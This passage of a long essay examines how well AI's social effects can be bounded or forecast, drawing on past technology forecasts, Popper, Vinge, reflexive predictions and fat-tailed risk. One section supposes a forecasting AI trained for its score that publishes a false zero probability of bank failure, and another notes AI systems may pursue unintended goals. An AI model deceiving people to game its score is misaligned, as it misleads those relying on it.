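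The 2023 study did better on this point. Its human raters scored mathematicians and writers as fully exposed when it gave full weight to tasks that need extra software. The two studies measured different things, since a tool that halves the time a task takes need not replace anyone. The later study's raters also already knew what GPT-4 could do, so its success is mostly evidence that people can describe the uses of a technology that already exists.

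Exposure has been much less reliable for predicting how much work AI changes. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about a tenth of the work within its reach, and its measured effects on employment were still small. A training college could therefore use an exposure measure to decide which courses to review first, but not how many places to cut.

### Work that does not exist yet

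An exposure measure also covers only tasks that somebody already does. The MIT Work of the Future Task Force (2020) reported that more than 60 per cent of the jobs Americans did in 2018 had not yet been "invented" in 1940. An economist in 1940 who rated every existing task perfectly would still have missed most of the jobs of 2018.

The omission is smaller over shorter periods. If new kinds of work appeared at a steady pace over those 78 years, they displaced about 1.2 per cent of the older kinds each year. After ten years, about 11 per cent of people would be doing work missing from the original list, and after thirty years about 30 per cent. This is only a rough guide to the future, because some new job titles describe specialised versions of old jobs, and AI could make new work appear faster or stop people from getting it.

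Forecasts of which parts of life will change tend to mention more losses than gains. A panel convened by Stanford University observed in 2016 that new jobs are harder to imagine in advance than the existing jobs that will probably disappear. A long list of threatened occupations beside a short list of new ones therefore partly reflects the limits of the forecaster's imagination.

### The record of long-range forecasts

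In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists judge the list, and they found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, but fewer than half were correct in each of the other fields. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80 per cent, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated in computing and communications but badly overconfident in the other fields.

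Some of the failures had little to do with engineering. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, pointed out that automated grocery stores were feasible but people did not want them. Kay thought that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated change in transport, materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

The field with the most accurate forecasts also changed more than people expected. Both can be true because Albright measured how many of the listed innovations happened, and a list can score well on that measure while omitting most of the important changes. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted home computers that would communicate with the outside world, but that forecast does not mention social networks, online dating or the decline of local newspapers. To put an upper bound on scope, a forecaster needs to know what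 share of the important changes were on the list. That share is hard to calculate because there is no agreed list of everything that changed.

Some evidence suggests that this second kind of score would be lower. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts in the relevant subject did no better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as unreliable as predictions of change, so forecasters could not have improved their accuracy just by predicting less change.

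More recently, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy: the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. The study also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but its data could not explain why. An earlier study by co-author Carie Mullins found that extending measured trends predicted dates more accurately than asking for opinions, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). It also warned against forecasts that give no date or measurable event. That advice is hard to follow when predicting which parts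 of life will change, because a forecaster can extend a trend only in something people already measure.

In 1995 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis published forecasts of a coming information revolution. When he reviewed them in 2017, he judged that he had been broadly right about its direction but had underestimated the reach of the internet and smartphones, through which most people came to experience it.

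### A forecast for 2030, checked in 2026

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) provides a direct test for AI. AI100 is a Stanford project that plans to review the field every few years for a century. For this first report, a panel of seventeen experts chose the eight areas where they thought AI was having, or would have, the greatest impact on a typical North American city. The table compares their expectations with the situation in late 2026, four years before the forecast period ends.

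| Area | What the panel expected by 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Self-driving vehicles are commonplace and people own fewer cars | Driverless taxis run in some cities, but most people still drive |
| Home and service robots | Robots deliver packages and clean offices, in narrow uses | Most home robots still only clean floors or cut grass |
| Healthcare | AI helps with diagnosis and checks scans, but does not replace radiologists | Doctors use chatbots and software that checks scans, and radiologists remain |
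| Education | Use of AI tutors grows, alongside human teachers | Students widely use general chatbots, and teachers remain |
| Low-resource communities | AI helps agencies with problems such as lead poisoning and food distribution | Individual projects exist, with little visible effect overall |
| Public safety | Police and agencies rely heavily on AI for surveillance, fraud detection and predicting crime | AI surveillance and fraud detection are common, but some cities have dropped crime prediction |
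| Employment | AI replaces tasks before whole jobs, though taxi and lorry drivers are at risk | AI has taken over some tasks, mainly in software and office work |
| Entertainment | It becomes more interactive and personalised | Software produces pictures, songs and videos on request |

The panel's list of eight areas where AI would matter was fairly good. AI has had a visible effect in at least five of them, and the panel was right to expect radiologists to keep their jobs. It was also justifiably cautious about entertainment, writing in AI100's *Imagining the Future (Annotated)* that the forms it would take were hard to predict precisely.

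The panel was less successful at predicting which changes would come first. It called transport the prime example of rapid adoption and cited a prediction that self-driving cars would be widespread by 2020. It thought research on robot arms might become useful in the home around 2025. Machines that move through the physical world have arrived more slowly than the panel expected, while machines that work with words and code have arrived faster. Frey and Osborne made the same mistake, but the two forecasts are not independent evidence because both drew on much the same technology in the same few years.

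The list also has some large gaps. Its eight areas do not include scientific research or software development, and AI100's *Employment and Workplace* mentions lawyers, radiologists, lorry drivers and gardeners but not programmers. The panel left out military uses because it had decided to study cities. None of the areas covers the effects of building AI, such as shortages of memory chips and gas turbines, which affect people who never use the technology.

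An assumption about how engineers would build AI explains part of this. The panel saw no sign of a "general purpose" AI, and wrote that each application needs "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". On that assumption, AI would reach new areas one at a time, and experts could predict the next ones from the projects under way. A general language model, however, can help with a contract, a computer program or a school essay without a separate research project for each. When the assumption failed, AI reached many areas at once, including some that nobody had been working on.

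The panel's list did cover programming and research, since both are employment, but a forecaster can make a list complete by making its categories broad. The panel also predicted that AI would gradually enter almost all employment sectors. That may well be correct, but it was too general to help a student in 2016 choose between a computer science degree and a licence to drive a lorry.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

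These gaps are examples of unawareness, the failure to think of a possibility at all. Someone who is uncertain whether AI will change transport or healthcare first can give each a probability, but cannot give one to an outcome they haven't thought of. A forecaster in 2016 who gave transport 50 per cent, healthcare 30 and education 20 would have used up the full 100 per cent and left nothing for software, despite having no evidence against it.

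The usual remedy is to add a catch-all category, "something else", and give it a share of the probability. The forecaster has no mechanism to reason from in choosing that share, because the category consists of whatever they cannot describe. Its consequences are just as hard to estimate, since it may contain both a new kind of video game and the collapse of a profession.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) examines how a rational person should deal with this problem and distinguishes two ways in which awareness can grow. Expansion adds a possibility that lies outside all the old ones, as when a tenant who wonders whether the rent will go up realises that the landlord could sell the flat. Refinement splits each of the old possibilities into finer ones, as when the tenant realises that interest rates matter to the choice between renting and buying. Software development was an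 expansion of the 2016 list of areas AI would change first. The discovery that AI would enter education through general chatbots, as well as through special tutoring programs, was a refinement.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all for every possibility they have missed, because defining it would take some idea of the complete set of possibilities, which the person lacks. They propose a more modest "subjective catch-all" for a broad class of possibilities that the person suspects exist and may later be able to describe. They think it differs only in degree from ordinary vague ideas. For example, a cyclist can allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing a flock of swooping magpies.

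de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disagrees about the general catch-all and argues that standard probability theory can handle it. On this view, all growth in awareness is refinement, because a person who learns of a new possibility is becoming able to distinguish things that used to be lumped together. The disagreement matters for the theory of rational belief. It makes less difference to a planner, who has to choose a number for "something else" on either view.

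A catch-all can change a decision even when its contents are unknown. Steele and Stefánsson use the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A government might favour this in every case it can describe and still decide against it, because it fears side effects that nobody has identified. To see how the sums work, suppose that the describable outcomes of a policy are worth 10 points on average and that "something else" has a 10 per cent chance. The expected value is

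0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × u

where u is the average value of the unknown outcomes. The policy is worth adopting unless u is below −90. If the chance of something else is 20 per cent, the threshold rises to −40. A planner who cannot put a value on the unknown can still ask whether it is likely to be as bad as that.

Past experience helps somewhat in estimating the probability of a surprise. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn which situations tend to surprise them, and they name radical technological change as a prime example. The early industrialists did not know that their factories would alter the climate, and in the late 1960s few people foresaw that linking computers would lead to pocket devices with access to much of human knowledge. The figures for new work are a rare measurement of such surprises. They suggest that a ten-year forecast of people's occupations should leave roughly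 a tenth for occupations not on the list. No comparable count exists for most other parts of life.

Steele and Stefánsson also discuss a consistency test they call Awareness Reflection. If a forecaster gives "something else" a 20 per cent chance, but expects to raise that to 30 per cent on finding out what it contains, the forecaster should raise it now. The test applies only when nothing but the forecaster's awareness will change. It can reveal that the forecaster does not really believe a figure, but not what the right figure is.

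Steele and Stefánsson found no general rule for revising the other probabilities once a new possibility comes to light. They reject a proposal by some economists to always keep the relative odds of the old possibilities the same. Under that proposal, if transport was twice as likely as education to change first, it would stay twice as likely after software joined the list. But a forecaster who learns that one program can write both code and essays has good reason to think education is now more likely than transport to change first. Discovering an unforeseen possibility can therefore change the relative odds of those already on the list.

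### A floor and a partial list

The scope of AI's impact has a fairly secure lower bound. People already use AI for programming, customer service, schoolwork and making pictures, and it is very unlikely that all of them will stop. A planner can add areas where use is growing quickly and the technology already works. The lower bound should be based on records of use rather than exposure scores, which indicate only that AI could affect a job. It will rise over time, and the planner can update it every few months.

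Only some direct effects can be given an upper bound, and only for a limited period. Limits on robot production, for example, make it very unlikely that humanoid robots will replace most manual workers by 2030. But manual workers could still be affected indirectly. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the wages of builders and cleaners change a great deal even though AI cannot do their work. A gardener who never uses a computer may lose customers when office workers lose their jobs, or pay more for electricity because of a new data centre.

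To set an upper bound on scope, a forecaster would therefore have to trace all these indirect effects as well as the direct ones, and show that none of them would affect some part of life. No exposure measure does this. The forecaster would also have to rule out uses that nobody has invented yet, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot predict knowledge they do not yet have. Planners who want to go beyond the lower bound, but say something more specific than that AI might affect everything, have only partial lists. The Stanford panel's list would still have been useful to a city council in 2016 if the council had kept some money and staff free for a problem that was not on it.

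## Feedback, new knowledge and the limits of prediction

Popper's point about unknown knowledge is part of a larger argument that he believed refuted every attempt to predict the course of history. If he was right, no amount of data or imagination would let anyone forecast how AI will change society. Other writers have reached similar conclusions from considering superhuman minds or how people react to forecasts. But a bound is a weaker claim than a detailed forecast, so it may be possible to establish one even if these arguments rule out detailed forecasts.

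### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper summarised his argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

He concluded that there can be no science of history comparable to physics, and that thinkers such as Marx, who claimed to have found history's laws, were attempting the impossible.

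Few people would dispute the first premise. Popper supported the second by reasoning that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who could fully describe a discovery would already have made it. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes both passages.

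Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. Defining "future knowledge" as things nobody knows yet guarantees that it is unknown, but does not show that there will be any. The objection is correct but makes little practical difference, because its author also expects unforeseen discoveries to shape history. A more useful objection is that people can expect a discovery without knowing what it will contain. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. Similarly, the experts who gave AI a 60 per cent chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 could not have written the proof.

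Popper's argument rules out forecasting the content of discoveries, but not their number, their timing or some of their uses. He wrote that the argument applied to history only as far as new knowledge influences history. Economists, for example, could still predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his view that most scientific predictions are conditional, with the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse without any "if" because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so long-range forecasts about it must include their conditions. Economic models produce limits of this form, such as "if people use AI for less than 4 per cent of all work, it will add little to growth".

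New knowledge can also invalidate a bound. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon face mass starvation. Malthus had in effect set an upper limit on how many people the land could feed, but he assumed the farming methods of his day and could not have known how much farmers would improve them. A bound is safest if it would hold whatever anyone discovered. A bound based on the amount of sunlight reaching the Earth meets this standard, but one based on the energy limit for present computer chips does not, because engineers could switch to another kind of chip.

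Some bounds assume that research methods stay as they are now, and these will expire sooner if AI speeds up research. A bound that would last through ten more years of research at today's pace would last only two years if research became five times as fast.

Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defended Popper against some of his critics but concluded that Popper's argument depends on a weak form of the doctrine it attacks. Its first premise looks like a forecast about history, since it assumes that knowledge will continue to shape events. This forecast is very safe, which suggests that a few other broad statements about the future are safe too.

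### Minds greater than ours

Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and that then "our models must be discarded". He had first met this problem when he tried to write a story about a person with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story.

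*Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after Vernor Vinge, explains the reasoning with a chess example. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play just as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance.

Vinge did make forecasts about the period before greater-than-human intelligence arrived. He expected automation to take over more and more skilled jobs, and wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He was much less specific about what would follow. He thought human extinction was possible, and compared how surviving humans might be treated with how people treat animals, which ranges from affection to slaughter.

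The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known reply to this kind of pessimism in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He cannot predict Kasparov's moves against a weaker grandmaster, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn, but can be confident of arriving. In both cases the observer knows what someone is trying to achieve and believes they can achieve it.

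*Vingean uncertainty* extends the chess example to show how much this knowledge adds. An observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make next. A second program chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. A surprising move is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue makes it, and probably a blunder if the random player does.

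The reply fails if the observer is wrong about the goal. A friend who secretly wants the visitor to miss the flight is more likely to make that happen the better they know the city. Developers cannot yet reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, so this is a serious weakness in the reply.

Knowing the players' goals is also not enough to predict the outcome when equally able players want opposite things. An observer who knows that two champions both want to win still cannot say which will. Competing companies and rival governments already use AI systems, as do criminals and the police.

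The reply is least useful for side effects. The visitor can predict that the car will reach the airport, but not how much fuel it will use or which streets will be noisier. Most of the effects that governments want to bound are side effects. Hardly anyone who builds or buys an AI system is trying to cause unemployment or raise the price of electricity, so knowing their goals does not reveal how large either effect will be.

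Limits on what a system can do are more dependable than guesses about what it will decide. Even the best chess player can have no more than nine queens on the board, because each side starts with one queen and eight pawns to promote. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice also knows a chess program will not reach out and knock over the board. The novice can rely on this only because the program cannot act outside the game. An AI agent with an email account and a company credit card can affect the world in many more ways, so an observer can rule out much less.

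### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Astronomers can publish the date of an eclipse without affecting it, but people who read a forecast about themselves may change their plans. This effect, called reflexivity, is one of the simplest kinds of feedback in a society. McDonough suggests that Marx's forecast of revolution helped to prevent one, because capitalists could read his books and reform their practices. The example shows how a forecast can prevent the event it predicts, though it would be hard to establish how much Marx's forecast contributed.

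Economists asked in the 1950s whether a forecaster could allow for such reactions and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied forecasts of market prices, and Herbert Simon studied election polls in the same year. Both papers showed that a correct public forecast can exist. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains their result with the equation

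p = R(P)

where P is the published forecast and p is the outcome after people have reacted to it. A forecast is self-consistent if the outcome equals it. At least one such forecast exists if the outcome has to stay within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast, meaning without sudden jumps.

A graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, shows why. The forecast is correct wherever the outcome curve meets the diagonal, because the two are equal there. The curve cannot start below the diagonal or end above it, so if it has no gaps, it must touch or cross the diagonal somewhere.

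Suppose an institute forecasts what share of firms will adopt a new AI tool, and some firms adopt it because they are afraid of falling behind. If p is now the published forecast, let the outcome be

0.3 + 0.4p

A forecast of 0.3 would be correct if nobody saw it, but publishing it raises the outcome to 0.42. Publishing 0.42 raises it to 0.468. The forecast that stays correct after publication solves p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5. The institute could find it by trial and error over several similar products, since each correction leaves only 40 per cent of the previous error. Trial and error would not work for an event that happens only once.

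A bound is easier to find in this case than a correct forecast. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the outcome must be between 0.3 and 0.7, whatever the institute publishes. Someone who knows only the strongest possible reaction can therefore set limits.

In other cases no published forecast can be correct. Suppose an AI system will cause a disaster unless the government bans it, and the government will ban it if and only if the official probability of disaster reaches 0.5. The disaster happens if forecasters publish a number below 0.5, and the ban prevents it if they publish 0.5 or more. The actual probability of disaster therefore drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold and never equals the published one.

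They can still truthfully say that the system will cause a disaster unless the government bans it. Popper's argument allows conditional statements of this kind. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for another reason, which is that officials who are told only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening cannot tell whether a particular policy would change that chance.

If the government responded gradually, a correct forecast would exist again. For example, if stricter rules reduced the danger steadily as the forecast, p, rose, so that the outcome was 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But laws often take effect at a threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. The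 1954 papers therefore show that a correct forecast can exist despite reflexivity, but not that one usually will.

Palacio-Vera adds that forecasters may never find a correct forecast even if one exists. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, they would need to know every equation that governs the market and how far people will believe their forecast.

Palacio-Vera's model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and their choices help spread out the traffic. Bank customers who withdraw their savings because they expect others to do so are trackers. The bank may fail if they all believe a forecast that it will, and it may survive if they all believe a forecast that it is safe. Either forecast can therefore come true because people believe it, so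 a bound has to include both outcomes unless something else rules one out.

Moore's law is an example of a forecast that became a target. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The chip industry later planned its work around this pace. From the 1990s it published roadmaps listing what each new generation of chips would require and when, so that the suppliers of machines, materials and software could be ready at the same time. Each company had a reason to keep to the schedule because it expected its rivals to do so.

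The long, steady trend was therefore partly a result of the forecast, and nobody can tell how fast chips would have improved without it. Progress still slowed as components approached the size of atoms, because the shared target could not remove physical limits.

Trends in AI may similarly depend on what investors believe. If they expect more computing power to produce better systems, they pay for it, and the systems improve. If they lost confidence, spending would fall and progress would probably slow, which would seem to confirm their doubts. Either forecast could come true because investors believed it, so a forecaster who wants a bound should consider what would happen to the trend if investment stopped.

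### Hit songs and family lives

To measure how much feedback adds to unpredictability, researchers would need to run the same history several times. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a way to do this with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom they recruited through a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to the songs, rate them and download them.

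The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest among eight worlds, where visitors also saw how many people in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the website ranked them by popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

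Different songs became hits in different worlds, and the differences were larger in the second experiment. The researchers used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

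In all eight worlds, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads than in the independent group. A forecaster could therefore have predicted that a few songs would dominate, but not which ones. Forecasts about AI products may have the same limitation wherever people choose what others are already using.

A simple model of this is an urn that contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The early draws matter most. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the final share will very probably be between about 60 and 78 per cent. In processes like this, a useful bound may be impossible to set at first but fairly easy to set later.

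Individual lives are hard to predict even with a great deal of information. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, which they described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used data from a long-running study of American children and their families, with 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job.

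The teams received the real outcomes for half of the families and used them to build their models. The organisers kept back other families' outcomes for the final test. They scored each model with

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error / the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no more accurate than predicting the average scores 0. The best models scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with predicting the average, their typical error was about 11 per cent smaller for the first two outcomes and less than 3 per cent smaller for the other four. Many teams used advanced machine learning, but the best models were only slightly more accurate than a simple one with four variables.

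These results show that thousands of measurements and many skilled teams may not be enough to predict such outcomes. They do not prove that such predictions are impossible, since the survey may have left out important facts about the families. Predicting what AI will do to a particular family would be harder, because it would also require an accurate forecast of the technology.

### Which totals stay predictable

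Totals can be predictable even when individual cases are not. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a reader pointed out that nobody can predict a single coin toss, but that about half of many tosses will be heads. In 10,000 tosses, there is about a 95 per cent chance of between 4,900 and 5,100 heads. The coin has no goal, so this kind of prediction does not require understanding anyone's intentions.

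It does depend on the tosses being independent. Suppose each of 1,500 families has a 6 per cent chance of eviction. The expected number of evictions is 90, and if the families' fates are independent, the total will usually be between about 72 and 108. But a recession could make many families lose their homes at once. The standard deviation of the share evicted, which measures how far it typically falls from its average, is

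√[0.06 × 0.94 × (r + (1 − r)/n)]

where n is the number of families and r is the correlation between any two of them. With r at only 0.01, the usual range for the total widens to roughly 16 to 164. Adding more families hardly helps, because the first term in the inner bracket does not shrink as n grows.

This makes AI's effect on employment harder to bound than the combined effect of many separate inventions. If each occupation faced its own unrelated machine, unexpectedly large effects in some would tend to offset unexpectedly small ones in others. But when the same few AI models can do work in hundreds of occupations, one advance can affect them all in the same year, and a fault in one model can disrupt thousands of firms on the same day.

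Some totals remain easy to bound because they are fixed or capped by definition. Music Lab's download shares added up to 100 per cent, and people cannot spend more than 24 hours a day with a chatbot. Feedback can also make a total more stable, as when drivers avoid busy roads. In labour markets, falling wages may encourage firms to hire some people who have lost their jobs, although the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show that this can leave them much poorer. Before relying on a total, a forecaster needs to find out whether people's reactions will reduce or increase a change.

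### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might be able to forecast AI's effects better than people can. In early 2026, Metaculus compared forecasting bots with ten professionals chosen for their past accuracy. Altogether, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of these. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and combined the answers of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

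It compared the two teams with the score

100 × ln(a / b)

where a and b are the probabilities that the professionals and the bots gave to what actually happened. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points. That is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer a probability of 50.6 per cent and giving it 50 per cent. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead had been 20 points, which is more like 61 per cent against 50. The new lead was too small to be statistically significant, and the 95 per cent interval ran from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4.

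Nine of the ten individual professionals still beat every individual bot. But nearly all the leading bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, and developers have released much stronger models since, so bots may well be ahead by now on questions of this kind.

All these questions had answers by the end of May 2026. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with their views about the long run, so a bot's skill over a few months is weak evidence that it can predict the 2040s.

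Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argues that even very advanced AI would face limits on such problems. One is the number of possibilities. Twenty yes-or-no events can combine in about a million ways, and thirty in about a billion. Another is deep uncertainty, where nobody knows the right model or the full list of outcomes. Pilditch thought AI could become better than people at this kind of reasoning, but in 2024 had seen no evidence that it already was. The Metaculus results provide that evidence for short-run questions, but they do not remove either limit.

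Small errors can also grow too fast for intelligence to help. The research group AI Impacts calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Parts of society may behave similarly, for instance when a close vote decides whether a country bans a technology.

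AI research is especially hard for AI forecasters to predict. Popper explicitly included calculating machines in his claim about predictors, and a system that could describe next year's discoveries in detail would already have made them. It could still estimate how many discoveries to expect, but even that estimate can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz reported that Claude estimated almost no chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, although Claude helped find the proof in November 2026.

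Reflexivity would also become more important if many people relied on the same AI forecaster. Suppose its published probability p for a bank failure changes the true probability to 0.2 + 0.4p. The only correct forecast is then 1/3, which has an expected Brier score of 0.222 (lower is better). If the system publishes a probability of zero instead, the true probability falls to 0.2 and the expected score improves to 0.2. Training the system to get the best score would therefore lead it to publish a false forecast, and depositors would believe that a bank with a one in five chance of failure was safe. Developers could avoid this by scoring only forecasts that nobody sees before the outcome, but a good record on secret forecasts would not show how accurate the system would be once people acted on its published ones.

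## Extreme outcomes and planning without an agreed upper limit

A town has to decide how high to build its flood walls even though it cannot predict its worst flood. The right height depends mainly on how much worse a rare flood is than an ordinary one. Governments preparing for machine intelligence face a harder version of this problem, because some forecasters take both catastrophe and explosive growth seriously and nobody has established a firm limit on either.

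### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme values stay likely enough to dominate the average. The usual thin-tailed example is the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes people's heights. The usual fat-tailed one is the power law, in which

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^k

where m is the smallest loss that counts and a lower k means a fatter tail. As Conte and Kelly (2021) note, a normally distributed quantity is more than three standard deviations above its average only 0.13 per cent of the time. It is more than six above about once in a billion, so doubling the distance makes the event over a million times rarer. Under a power law with k at 2, doubling the size of a loss makes it only four times rarer, however large it already is.

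Past maximums do not bound future ones under either distribution. If n past events and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the tail. But the shape affects how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. If the tallest person so far is three standard deviations above the average, the next record holder has less than a one in a million chance of being more than six above. Under a power law with k at 1, half of new records are at least double the old one.

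The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 is a real example. It was six times larger than the most powerful one previously measured there, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*. If earthquakes were distributed like heights, it would have been like meeting a woman 20 feet tall.

Averages from past records are also unreliable. With k at 1.1, the worst 1 per cent of events cause about two-thirds of all the harm, yet a history of 50 events has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. Averaging such a history would usually underestimate the danger. AI has hardly any history to average. Hanson's estimates contain two large jumps in economic growth, which is too few to tell whether such jumps have a fat tail.

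### Whether something happens and how much it matters

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, distinguished yes-or-no predictions from situations in which the gain or loss can vary in size. The distinction affects most expert forecasts about AI. Most real risks can vary in size, so a model error or an unforeseen extreme can matter a great deal. These do little damage to a yes-or-no forecast, because even the most extreme event counts only as a "yes".

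Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI accidents will cost a country more than $10 billion next year. If the losses follow a power law, the average loss in years that pass this threshold is

$10 billion × k / (k − 1)

This is $15 billion when k is 3, $30 billion when k is 1.5 and $110 billion when k is 1.1. A perfect forecaster would answer 5 per cent in all three cases and get the same score, but an insurance fund would need about seven times as much money in the last case as in the first.

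Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, complained that researchers too often conflate forecasts of whether an event will happen with forecasts of how much benefit or harm it will bring. His complaint applies to any tournament question about whether growth will exceed some figure, because the answers don't show by how much. Karger and colleagues lost similar information when they counted all growth forecasts above 10 per cent as 10 per cent.

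Tetlock later defended forecasting tournaments against Taleb's broader attacks, and yes-or-no forecasts do suit some decisions, such as whether to evacuate a building. Organisers could also ask how likely losses are to exceed several thresholds. If forecasters thought a loss above $100 billion was a tenth as likely as one above $10 billion, their answers would imply a tail exponent, k, of 1. But so few events pass the highest thresholds that nobody can check whether forecasters are good at judging them.

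### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A fat tail can result from ignorance alone, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considered how much people will be able to consume in about two centuries, after subtracting the damage from warming. Let C be that amount as a multiple of today's consumption, and let Y be the natural logarithm of C. His main example begins with a thin tail, by assuming that Y follows a normal distribution.

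The standard deviation of Y, its scale parameter, sets how widely outcomes spread. In the climate case, much of the uncertainty about this parameter comes from not knowing how many degrees of warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will eventually cause. People have to estimate the parameter from a limited number of past observations, which may fit a moderate value best but cannot quite rule out a much larger one.

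A forecaster must therefore average over all possible scales, weighting each by its plausibility. The average of these normal distributions is a Student's t distribution, whose tail follows a power law. With about ten observations, an outcome five estimated standard deviations below the mean is roughly 900 times as likely as it would be if the scale were known. More observations make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law for any finite number of them.

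An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have very little. Economists commonly set its value at C^(−a), where a is the same number as in the theory of interest rates. If a is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. As Y falls, this value rises exponentially while the probability falls only as a power. Their product eventually grows without limit, so the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to secure a little for their descendants.

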